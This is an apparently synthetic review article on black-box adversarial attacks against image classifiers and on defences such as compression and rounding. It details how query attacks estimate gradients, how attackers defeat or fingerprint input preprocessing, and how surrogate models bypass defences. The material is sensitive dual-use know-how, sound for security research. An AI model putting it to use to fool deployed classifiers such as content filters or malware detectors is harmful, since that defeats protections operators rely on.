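# How defences against adversarial examples hold up under black-box attacks with few queries

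## Black-box query attacks and how their success is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Given a photograph, for example, it might return "tabby cat". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although its true class stays the same. People who look at the altered photograph still see the cat and usually notice nothing odd, but the classifier returns "toaster". Neural networks of every common design have this weakness, which matters wherever someone gains by fooling one, as with content filters or malware detectors.

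Much of the early research assumed that the attacker has a copy of the model and can use its parameters to compute which way to change each pixel. These white-box attacks are strong, but most potential attackers of a commercial service don't have a copy of its model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attacker sends an input, reads the output, alters the input and sends it again. Each exchange is a query, and the query budget is the most queries the attacker may send for one input. Budgets matter because queries take time and cost money, and because a long run of near-identical images may expose the attacker. About a hundred queries are often enough to fool an ordinary, undefended image classifier.

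Whether a defence holds up depends a good deal on which attack researchers tried against it, how many queries they allowed, and how they measured success.

### What the attacker may change and see

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to the input, measured by a stated norm, which is a rule for combining many changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A common ℓ∞ budget is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 12.75 of the 255 brightness levels, so the attacker may raise or lower every colour value by up to that amount. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A usual ℓ2 budget for photographs is 5 on the same scale. This is too small to allow a shift of 0.05 in every value of a 224-by-224 colour image,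 which has 150,528 values, because that shift has an ℓ2 norm of about 19.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, state the definition formally. For an image $x$ of true class $y$, the altered image $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example when

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \leq \epsilon,$$

where $f_k$ is the score the classifier gives to class $k$ and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. This describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong class, which takes many more queries. Research on defences mostly measures the untargeted kind.

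The information in each answer matters as much as the number of answers. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the class scores or probabilities that the service returns, while in a decision-based attack the attacker sees only the label. Real services can return something in between. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, which at the time returned "confidence scores" for a handful of top classes that did not sum to one.

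Scores are valuable because they show progress before the label changes. Most score-based attackers track the margin loss, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

$$L(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x).$$

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" 0.80 and "dog" 0.15. The margin loss is the difference, 0.65. If a small change to the picture brings the scores to 0.74 and 0.20, the loss drops to 0.54, so the attacker knows to keep the change even though the label is still "cat". An attacker who sees only labels could not tell that the change helped. An untargeted attack succeeds when the loss falls below zero.

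### Estimating the gradient

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each colour value in the image. An attacker who has the gradient knows how to nudge every value at once so that the loss falls fastest. White-box attackers can compute the gradient, but black-box attackers have to infer it from queries.

The plainest method is to change one value a little, send the image, see how far the loss moved, and repeat for each of the other 150,527. Ilyas and colleagues put the cost of earlier targeted attacks, including those that worked value by value, at millions of queries per image. It is far cheaper to move all the values together in a random direction and to average over several such directions:

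$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \mu u_i) - L(x)}{\mu}\, u_i.$$

Here each $u_i$ is an image of random noise and $\mu$ is a small step size. The fraction is a finite difference, meaning the change in loss divided by the size of the step that caused it. A direction along which the loss rises steeply gets a large positive weight and a direction along which it falls gets a negative one, so the weighted average points roughly uphill. The attacker then steps the other way and clips the result so that it stays within the perturbation budget:

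$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t - \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_t)\big),$$

with $\eta$ the size of the step and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the clipping.

This is essentially the NES attack, which Ilyas and colleagues adapted from "natural evolutionary strategies". They sent the noise in mirrored pairs, $x + \mu u$ and $x - \mu u$, to make the estimate less erratic. The attack is weak when queries are limited, because an attacker with $Q$ queries who spends $N$ on each estimate gets only $Q/N$ steps. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, used 60 noise samples per estimate on photographs. At that rate a hundred queries allow at most one step, so a defence that stops NES at a hundred queries has withstood only a very weak attack.

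Two later attacks use queries more efficiently. In Bandit, by Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, the gradient is assumed to change little from one step to the next and to be similar for neighbouring pixels, so the attacker keeps a running estimate of it on a coarse grid of tiles and updates that estimate every few queries. SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, estimates only the signs of the gradient's components. The attacker shifts every pixel value up or down by the full perturbation budget, then flips the direction for large blocks of the image, keeps the flips that lower the loss, and moves on to smaller blocks.

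### Random search: Square Attack

Square Attack needs no gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the model with the result, and keeps the change only if the margin loss has fallen. This kind of random search dates from the 1960s, and Andriushchenko and colleagues contributed a way of choosing which changes to propose.

In the ℓ∞ version of the attack, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe up or down by the full budget. If that fools the classifier, the attack ends. Otherwise, the attacker picks a square at a random position and shifts each colour channel within it up or down by the full budget, using the same shift for every pixel in the square. The attacker then uses one query to check whether the loss has dropped. The attacker starts with large squares to find weak spots, then uses smaller ones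 to refine the changes. The first squares cover about 5% of the image, or roughly 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. With 10,000 iterations available, the attacker halves that area after 10 iterations, again after 50, again after 200, and so on.

Each of these choices saves queries, as tests in the same paper showed by removing them one at a time. The tests used a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the changed pixels scattered at random and every sign chosen independently, the attack needed 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour channel of a square a single sign reduced it to 73. The likely reason is that such networks first pass an image through small square filters, and a uniform square changes the output of many filters as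 much as possible. The stripes matter most to an attacker with few queries. Starting from them instead of from random noise cut the median from 26 queries to 11. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, which means that the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures on which the attack succeeded.

### Searching with labels only

An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell a nearly successful change from a useless one. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, such as random noise or a picture of something else. The attacker moves this image step by step towards the original, checking that the label stays different. The search follows the class boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label changes, to find the point on it nearest to the original.

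Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2018, does this with a random walk. At each step the attacker moves the current image in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original image constant, then moves it slightly closer to the original. The attacker keeps the new image if the model still misclassifies it and discards it otherwise. The attacker shortens the steps when too many fail and lengthens them when most succeed. The method is simple but slow, because each query yields only a yes or no about one random step.

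HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, returns to gradient estimation. The attacker first runs a binary search between the original image and the current adversarial one, checking labels until the image sits right at the boundary, where small changes can flip the label. The attacker then sends a batch of slightly noisy copies and averages their noise, flipping the sign for copies that are classified correctly. The average points away from the correct class. The attacker moves the image in that direction, returns to the boundary with another binary search, and repeats the process. Each round's estimate takes a hundred queries or more, so a budget of a few hundred allows only two or three rounds.

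SurFree (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) was built for such small budgets and does not estimate gradients. The attacker picks a random direction and takes the plane that contains the original image, the current boundary point and that direction. In this plane the attacker draws the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the boundary point. Every other point on the circle is closer to the original than the boundary point is, and if the boundary is straight within the plane, its nearest point to the original lies on the circle. One or two queries show whether moving along the circle keeps the label wrong. If it does, a short binary search finds how far to go. If not, the attacker has lost only those queries and tries another direction.

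Label-only attacks still need many more queries than attacks that can see the model's scores. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that targeted attacks took a median of 11,550 queries with full probabilities and 2.7 million with labels alone. Later methods have greatly reduced the number for label-only attacks, but Dashtbani and colleagues still describe score-based attacks as needing dozens of queries and label-only attacks as needing thousands. Most defence research therefore concentrates on scores. A defence that only disturbs the scores is still open to label-only attacks, though these take longer.

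### Help from a surrogate model

The attacker may have a surrogate model, which is another classifier for the same task as the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to build an adversarial example and sends it to the target without using any feedback. This works surprisingly often, because models trained on the same task tend to share weaknesses. When it fails, the attacker can combine the surrogate with queries. The transferred image can be the starting point for a query attack, or the surrogate's gradient can guide the search. To guide the search, the attacker draws random directions near the surrogate's gradient, or only from the directions that several surrogates suggest, and queries the target to find out which ones help.

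Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of these methods in *BlackboxBench*. They reimplemented 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in one code base, so that differences in results would come from the attacks and not the programming, and ran them on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Score-based attacks with surrogate guidance did best at every perturbation budget tested and reached high success rates with the fewest queries. MCG did best overall, followed closely by PRGF. The best label-only attack also used a surrogate. Square Attack was the best of the random-search methods.

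This ranking matters for nearly every defence result, because defence papers mostly omit attacks that use surrogates. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tests only with Square Attack, because BlackboxBench identifies it as the strongest score-based attack. That is true only among attacks without a surrogate. An attacker with a good surrogate would probably need fewer queries than the published tests suggest. But a good surrogate may be hard to get. Training one takes a lot of computation, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, and Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples hardly transfer between ordinary models and models trained to resist attack.

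### How many queries an undefended model withstands

The table gives results for untargeted attacks on undefended models, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Its last source is *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | Images and model | Attack | Query budget | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Square | 10,000 | 100% | 73 |
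| Dashtbani and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Square | 10,000 | 100% | 74 |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SignHunter | 10,000 | 100% | 314 |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Bandit | 10,000 | 99.6% | 428 |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | NES | 10,000 | 99.34% | 1,406 |
| Javeri and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Square | 1,000 | 99.47% | 134 |
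| Javeri and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Bandit | 1,000 | 87.05% | 252 |
| Javeri and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Square | 1,000 | 99.38% | 112 |

Square Attack breaks an undefended network almost every time, using roughly 70 to 130 queries. The counts range from 74 to 134 on the same type of network, so a single count is only a rough guide. Different samples of pictures could explain some of the difference, as could the schedule for shrinking the squares, which the attacker normally rescales to the query budget.

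ResNet-50 is fairly easy to attack. Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack on three other networks with 2,500 queries per image. WideResNet-50 still correctly classified 1.6% of the images it had got right before the attack, RegNet-Y 3.1%, and MaxViT-T, a newer design, 15.1%. Zheng and colleagues saw the same tendency with other models. Based on pictures of the class boundaries, they suggest that older networks have fragmented boundaries, so many images lie close to one, while newer networks have smoother boundaries that lie further from the images. Individual images vary for the same reason, and those far from any boundary take many more queries with any attack.

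"Limited queries" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Javeri and colleagues allow 1,000 queries per input, Fu and colleagues 2,500, and Dashtbani and colleagues 10,000, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did before them. Some tests of detectors that remember earlier queries allow 100,000. Ilyas and colleagues capped their main attack at a million, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, let NES run for up to 5 million. All of these budgets are far above one hundred queries, so to assess an attacker with that limit, one has to look at medians, or at plots of success against the number of queries, such as the one Andriushchenko and colleagues drew for the first 200.

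The perturbation budget affects success rates as much as the query budget does, so a success rate means little unless both budgets are given. When Zheng and colleagues allowed a change of one brightness level in 255, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32 levels, every attack except NES succeeded on all of them.

### The measures, and a trap in the averages

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds an adversarial example within both budgets. Researchers usually attack only images that the model classifies correctly, because the others are already misclassified. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The two measures add up to 100% if the test set contains only correctly classified images, as in the work of Fu and colleagues, where an accuracy under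 attack of 1.6% means a success rate of 98.4%. On an ordinary test set, the model's own mistakes also lower its accuracy under attack. For example, if a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and the attack succeeds on a fifth of those, its accuracy under attack is 72%. Most papers also report how much the defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs, because a large drop would make the defence useless.

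The third common measure, the average number of queries, is misleading because researchers compute it only over successful attacks. When a defence stops the attack on all but the easiest images, the average covers only those images, so the defence appears to have reduced the number of queries the attack needs.

Dashtbani and colleagues report an extreme case. Bandit broke an undefended ResNet-18 on every CIFAR-10 image, using 213 queries on average. With random logit scaling, a defence that distorts the returned scores by a random factor, Bandit succeeded on only 1.56% of images, using 4.4 queries on average. The average fell almost fifty-fold because it covers only the successful attacks, presumably on images so close to a decision boundary that the first few changes tipped them over. On all the other images, the attack used its full budget of 10,000 queries and failed. If those queries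 are included, the defence raises the average from 213 to about 9,800.

The distortion can also make a strong attack look slow. In ℓ2 tests on the Inception v3 network, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and an older attack, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA had failed on 35.5% of the images and Square on only 7.1%, so Square's average included hard images on which SimBA had failed. On the images that every attack in the comparison had broken, Square averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

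The query budget also affects the average, because no successful attack can use more queries than the budget allows. On ResNet-50, Bandit averages 252 queries with a budget of 1,000 and 428 with a budget of 10,000. The average is lower with the smaller budget only because the attack ran out of queries on the images that would have raised it. This is also why its success rate is 87% with the smaller budget and above 99% with the larger one. The median has the same problem if it is taken only over successes. Success rates at several stated budgets avoid the problem, and where a paper gives them they deserve more weight than its averages.

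### Why the attacker must know about the defence

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack may lower it. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of a handwritten-digit network trained to resist attacks. The network would have looked safe if tested only with SignHunter, against which it kept 94.9% accuracy. At the same ℓ2 budget, it kept 36.0% against a white-box attack restarted a hundred times and 2.4% against Square Attack. The network's gradients were a nearly useless guide, a condition called gradient masking, so attacks that relied on them did poorly.

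A defence can also be designed in a way that makes it look more robust than it is. Many defences interfere with one step of the standard attacks, and an attacker who knows this can change that step, producing what is called an adaptive attack. The best-known kind, the averaging attack or expectation over transformation, counters defences based on randomness by repeating each query and averaging the answers until the noise cancels out. Other adaptive attacks are cruder but still effective. One prominent defence alters the returned scores so that, over part of their range, an attack that is making progress appears to be failing. Fu and colleagues let the attacker switch direction whenever the search stalled, and accuracy under attack on RegNet-Y fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

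It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows which defence is in place, since defences are published and a service cannot count on keeping its choice secret. Dashtbani and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows the method and its implementation, and lacks only the random number drawn for each query.

When queries are limited, adapting an attack to a defence can use up much of the budget, a problem that white-box research never had to consider. An averaging attack that sends every image ten times gets only 100 steps from 1,000 queries. An attacker who adapts to the wrong defence can do worse than one who does not adapt. Fu and colleagues also tried several modified versions of Square Attack on undefended networks. The ordinary attack left WideResNet-50 with 1.6% accuracy. A version that sometimes accepts a worse image, to escape dead ends that a defence might create, left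 it with 58.1%, because those detours only waste queries on an undefended network. It is therefore sensible to run several attacks against each defence and judge it by the lowest accuracy that any of them leaves, as Fu and colleagues do.

### Where a defence can act

A query passes through several stages, and a defender can intervene at any of them:

- at the input, by compressing, rounding or adding noise to the image before the model processes it;
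- inside the model, by adding noise to its internal features;
- at the output, by altering the scores before the user receives them;
- in the query history, by storing past queries and looking for suspicious similarity among them;
- in training, by teaching the model on adversarial examples beforehand.

The stage at which a defence acts determines whether it can reduce accuracy and which attackers it can stop. Changes made before the prediction may flip the label of a clean image. Changes made to the scores afterwards can leave every label intact, which protects accuracy but makes the defence useless against an attacker who reads only labels.

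The stage at which a defence acts also affects which measure changes. In tests of targeted attacks on ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the success rate, while the successful attacks took about as many queries as before. Adding random noise to the input lowered the success rate only slightly, but attackers needed more queries. Such noise may therefore stop an attacker limited to a hundred queries, though it would mostly just slow down one with 10,000.

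## Fixed input transformations such as compression and rounding

A service can alter every image before classifying it, for example by compressing it, rounding its colour values or shrinking it. The aim is to remove the attacker's small changes while keeping the subject recognisable. This needs little or no change to the model, and many services already resize and compress uploads.

### The transformations and the case for them

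In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Guo and colleagues used 3 bits, which gives 8 levels instead of the usual 256. Any change too small to push a value to another level disappears. JPEG compression instead divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most heavily for the fine ones. It is therefore most likely to remove faint, fine-grained changes.

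Cropping and rescaling cuts out part of the image and enlarges it to the size the network expects, which moves and stretches the attacker's pattern. The hope is that the pattern works only at its original position and scale.

The other two methods rebuild the image. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them:

$$\min_{z}\; \| m \odot (z - x) \|_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z).$$

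Here $x$ is the incoming image, $z$ is the rebuilt one, and $m$ is 1 for the pixels kept and 0 for the rest. $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a large $\lambda$ favours smooth images. Image quilting replaces the incoming image with a mosaic of 5-by-5-pixel patches that resemble it, taken from a database of a million clean patches, so no pixel the attacker changed reaches the network.

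Rounding, JPEG compression, resizing to a fixed size and cropping at a fixed position are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Guo and colleagues' cropping is random because it averages the predictions for 30 randomly placed crops. Total variation minimisation chooses pixels at random, and quilting is random if it picks among several similar patches instead of always taking the closest.

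Guo and colleagues tested attackers who had an ordinary ResNet-50 and built adversarial examples on it without knowing about the transformation. The undefended network failed on nearly all of these images. It classified 40–60% of them correctly with random crops and 30–40% with total variation minimisation or quilting, out of a possible 76%. Retraining the network on quilted images let it withstand 80–90% of the attacks. Rounding and JPEG compression were weak in a further test, where the attackers could use the retrained networks but still not the transformation. None of these attackers sent queries, so the experiments provide little evidence about a black-box attacker who adapts to the network's answers.

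### Blocking gradients does not stop an attacker who never computes them

A white-box attacker computes a gradient by working backwards through every operation between the score and the pixels. Rounding breaks this calculation because its slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them. Guo and colleagues considered this a strength and argued that a good transformation should be both impossible to differentiate and random.

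Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how little protection this gives. The transformed image looks much like the original, so the attacker can run the real transformation on the way forward and pretend on the way back that it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)},$$

where $g$ is the transformation and $f$ the classifier. The result is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. With this trick, and with averaging to deal with the randomness, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' defence to 0%.

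A query attacker doesn't need to approximate the transformation's gradient. Square Attack, for example, uses only the margin loss, which it computes from the model's scores for the transformed input. Black-box attacks can therefore do better than white-box ones, which Athalye and colleagues treat as a warning sign because a white-box attacker has strictly more information. The paper that introduced Boundary Attack, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), lists greater robustness to simple defences as an advantage of using only labels. This was too optimistic, because transformations can hinder query attacks in another way.

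### What hinders a query attack

Suppose the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ and the transformation $t$ erases it, so that $t(x+\delta) = t(x)$. The classifier then receives the same image and returns the same scores. The attacker has used a query and learned only that this change made no difference.

How often this happens depends on the size of the changes. If a service rounds 256 brightness levels to 8, those 8 levels lie about 36 units apart (255 divided by 7), with 7 thresholds between them. If the pixel values are evenly spread, raising all of them by $\delta$ units pushes a share of about $7\delta/256$ over a threshold. An increase of one unit therefore changes about 3% of the rounded values, and an increase of 12.75 units, the common limit of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, changes about 35%. Each value that crosses a threshold jumps by a full 36 units, and the rest stay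 the same.

An attacker who estimates gradients from one-unit steps gets very poor information from this model. If the attacker changes one colour value at a time, about 97 queries in 100 return unchanged scores, and the other three give a slope about 36 times too steep. Changing all the values together avoids unchanged scores, but the estimate still assumes that every value moved a little, when a few moved a lot and the rest did not move at all.

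Square Attack suffers much less, because it always uses the full budget. Its opening stripes push about 35% of the values over a threshold. When a later square flips a value from lowered to raised, the value moves by 25.5 units, which is enough to cross a threshold about 70% of the time. A large square contains thousands of values, so almost every query changes the rounded image. These percentages don't hold everywhere in a real photograph. A patch of even sky midway between two thresholds needs a shift of at least 16 units to cross one, which is more than the budget allows, so changes there have no effect. But an attacker who tries squares all over the image will soon find areas where they do.

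Rounding can also help the attacker. Raising a pixel just below a threshold by one unit makes its rounded value jump by 36, so an attacker who knows where the thresholds are can get a large effect from a tiny perturbation.

### Tests with scores: GenAttack

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested a score-based attack that makes large changes. The attacker starts with a small population of copies of the image, each altered with random noise drawn from the whole perturbation budget. After querying the model with each copy, the attacker favours those that score best, mixes pixel values from pairs of them, adds fresh noise and repeats. The attack is a form of random search and does not estimate a gradient.

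All the attacks in the table are targeted, so the comparison with the undefended model matters more than the absolute query counts.

| Images | Transformation | ℓ∞ budget | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG, quality 75 | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| CIFAR-10 | Total variation minimisation | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |
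| ImageNet | None | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| ImageNet | Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| ImageNet | JPEG, quality 75 | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |

Bit-depth reduction barely lowered the success rate, but it raised the median number of queries by half on ImageNet and more than tripled it on CIFAR-10. The real increase is somewhat larger, since the medians cover only successful attacks. It is unclear how coarse the rounding was, because Alzantot and colleagues write that they "reduced" 3 bits, which could mean that they kept 32 levels rather than the 8 that Guo and colleagues used.

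The JPEG results are harder to interpret because the attacker had a perturbation budget of 0.15, three times the usual 0.05, which allows changes of 38 brightness levels. Even so, the attack needed two to four times as many queries as on the undefended model, so JPEG compression may hold up considerably better at 0.05 than it appears to in the table. Total variation minimisation took by far the most queries to beat, mainly because it is random and the attacker therefore sent every image 32 times and averaged the answers. It also cut the network's accuracy on clean images from 80% to 40% when the network had not been retrained for it.

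The same paper also tested ZOO, an older attack that estimates the slope one colour value at a time. On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 8% of images with bit-depth reduction and on none with JPEG compression. This fits the rounding example, but ZOO had succeeded on only 18% of images on the undefended network, so its success rate could not fall far. An attacker can often get round such transformations by taking larger steps, so Alzantot and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that many attacks based on gradient estimation cannot be applied directly to them.

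These papers don't test Square Attack against rounding or JPEG compression. If these defences increased its query count as much as they did GenAttack's, an untargeted Square Attack that takes about 70 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 would take roughly 100 to 300. This is a guess, because the two attacks search differently. An increase of that size would matter to an attacker limited to 100 queries, but hardly to one allowed 1,000.

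### Tests with labels only: what knowing the transformation is worth

The most careful study of the problem is by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. A preprocessor is anything that alters the image before classification, whether or not it is meant as a defence. They attacked a ResNet-18 using only its output labels, with 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They reported the average ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation the attack found, rather than a success rate, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The usual limit on perturbation size is 5.

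The table gives their results for untargeted HopSkipJump. "Default" means the attacker doesn't know about the preprocessor and uses the standard settings, and "tuned" means the same attacker uses the best settings found. The last column is for a tuned attacker who knows exactly what the preprocessor does.

| Preprocessor | Unaware, default | Unaware, tuned | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 3.6 | – |
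| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 28.5 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 29.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 30.4 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 32.3 | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 29.6 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Sitawarin and colleagues say that a single preprocessor can make attacks up to seven times less effective. That figure compares 28.5 with 3.7, so it applies to an attacker who keeps the default settings. If the attacker tunes those settings, the gap for resizing shrinks to a factor of about 4.5.

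The row for 8 bits is the most striking, because saving a picture as an ordinary image file already rounds it to 8 bits, and nobody does that as a defence. HopSkipJump's default steps are apparently so small that even this rounding erases much of their effect. A larger step-size setting, often a hundred or a thousand times the default, fixes this, and the attacker can find it by trial and error without knowing anything about the preprocessor. Testing a rounding defence with HopSkipJump's default settings is therefore close to meaningless.

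Knowing the preprocessor helps in different ways depending on what it does. With cropping and resizing, the attacker can avoid it altogether. The attacker shrinks the image to 224 pixels beforehand, sends it at that size and runs an ordinary attack, so the service has nothing left to resize. Afterwards the attacker has to find a full-size image that shrinks to the adversarial one. Resizing is a linear operation, which one can write as a matrix $M$, and the smallest suitable change has an exact formula:

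$$\hat{x}_{\text{large}} = x_{\text{large}} + M^{+}(\hat{x}_{\text{small}} - x_{\text{small}}),$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, the nearest thing to running the resizing backwards. This last step takes no queries.

The resizing in the table keeps only one pixel in about 21. An unaware attacker who spreads changes evenly over the large image therefore wastes most of them, and the ℓ2 norm should be larger by a factor of the square root of 21, or about 4.6. This matches the measured ratio of 16.5 to 3.6. The finding doesn't carry over to attacks with an ℓ∞ budget, where changing a pixel that the service later drops doesn't reduce how much the other pixels can change. Square Attack's large uniform squares, for example, should survive resizing almost intact.

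Services sometimes protect the resizing step, because an attacker can plant pixels in a large picture that form a different picture when it is shrunk. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022), by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, reports that most such protections fail against a label-only attacker who accounts for the scaling and the classifier together.

Rounding and JPEG compression are harder to avoid, since the attacker can't send an image that skips them. Instead, the attacker applies the same transformation to each noisy copy before sending it and checks which part of the noise is left:

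$$u'_b = \frac{t(x + \alpha u_b) - t(x)}{\| t(x + \alpha u_b) - t(x) \|_2}.$$

Here $u_b$ is the noise, $\alpha$ is its size, and $u'_b$ is the direction in which the image actually moved. The attacker averages the $u'_b$ instead of the $u_b$, so pixels that did not change no longer contribute to the average.

4-bit rounding and JPEG compression made the system easier to fool for the aware attacker, who needed smaller perturbations than on the bare network. With 5,000 queries and JPEG at quality 60, the perturbation needed was 1.5 instead of 3.6. The likely reason is that, as in the rounding example, a tiny change in the right place pushes a value over a threshold and produces a much bigger change.

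Knowing the preprocessor doesn't always restore an attack's full strength. When the preprocessor was one neural network that compresses and rebuilds images, attackers who knew it reduced the perturbation only from 25.1 to 15.8. Chains of preprocessors also kept some of their effect. In a targeted QEBA attack, the average perturbation was 19.1 without preprocessing and 122.4 when the service resized, cropped and rounded the image to 8 bits. An attacker who knew the whole chain reduced it to 97.9.

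The benefit of knowing the transformation also depends on how many queries the attacker has. Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA with budgets from 500 to 50,000 queries. For resizing, this knowledge reduced the perturbation by a factor of about 4.5 to 4.8 at every budget. For JPEG compression, the factor was 2.5 above 10,000 queries but only 1.1 at 500. An attacker with few queries therefore gains almost nothing from knowing about the compression, at least when the attack is targeted and the attacker sees only labels.

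### Finding out which transformation is in place

The attacker has to learn the type of preprocessor and its settings, such as the output size, resizing method or JPEG quality. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing and checking.

The attacker first looks for two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels. A binary search finds such a pair in about 40 queries. The pair is so close to the class boundary that almost any disturbance will push both images to the same side. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor, such as resizing to 256 pixels, and alters both images so that this preprocessor would still produce exactly the same outputs. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before and the labels don't change. Otherwise its inputs change, and at least one label will probably flip. The attacker repeats the test until chance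 is an unlikely explanation for the result, and tries another preprocessor if the guess was wrong.

They tried this on ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a company that makes models available online, sampling ten for each experiment:

| What the attacker had to identify | Average queries |
|---|---|
| A crop of any size | 52 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 |
| Resizing, among sizes in common use | 49 |
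| Resizing, any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

The attacker has to identify the preprocessor only once per service, so the extra queries matter little to someone who wants to fool a classifier with hundreds of images. Someone with a hundred queries in total, however, would use up half or more before starting the attack. The method works only if the right preprocessor is among the guesses, which is likely for standard resizing and compression but unlikely for a transformation that the defender invented and kept secret.

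### Attacks through a surrogate model

An attacker can also get around the problem by training a surrogate on the defended system's answers. Mahmood, van Dijk, Gurevin and Nguyen (2020) tested nine defences this way in *Beware the Black-Box*. They left out attacks that rely on queries alone, arguing that even slight randomness stops such attacks, but this reason doesn't apply to a fixed transformation.

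The attacker in their tests has some of the defender's training images, sends them to the defended model for labels, and trains a small network on the results. The attacker then adds altered copies of the images, gets labels for them, and trains the network again. Finally, the attacker runs white-box attacks on this surrogate to produce the adversarial examples.

Three of the nine defences use fixed transformations. Feature Distillation is a form of JPEG compression that rounds least where the classifier needs detail. ComDefend compresses and rebuilds the image with neural networks, adding a little noise in between. BUZz runs several classifiers, each behind its own secret transformation, and rejects the image as an attack unless all of them agree. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the attack that was most effective against the undefended network. The defence columns give the change in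 accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

| Training images the attacker has | Accuracy with no defence | Feature Distillation | ComDefend | BUZz, 8 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | −3.6 | +10.9 | +20.0 |
| 25% | 59.7% | −14.6 | +7.8 | +37.4 |
| 50% | 42.6% | −1.0 | −6.7 | +52.1 |
| 75% | 39.2% | +0.7 | −6.3 | +55.0 |
| 100% | 25.9% | +13.8 | +8.4 | +66.7 |

Feature Distillation mostly had no effect on robustness or reduced it, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by 21 points. ComDefend lowered clean accuracy by only 4 points but was little better as a defence. A surrogate trained on the defended model's labels also learns the transformation, so a single fixed transformation does little to stop attacks made with that surrogate.

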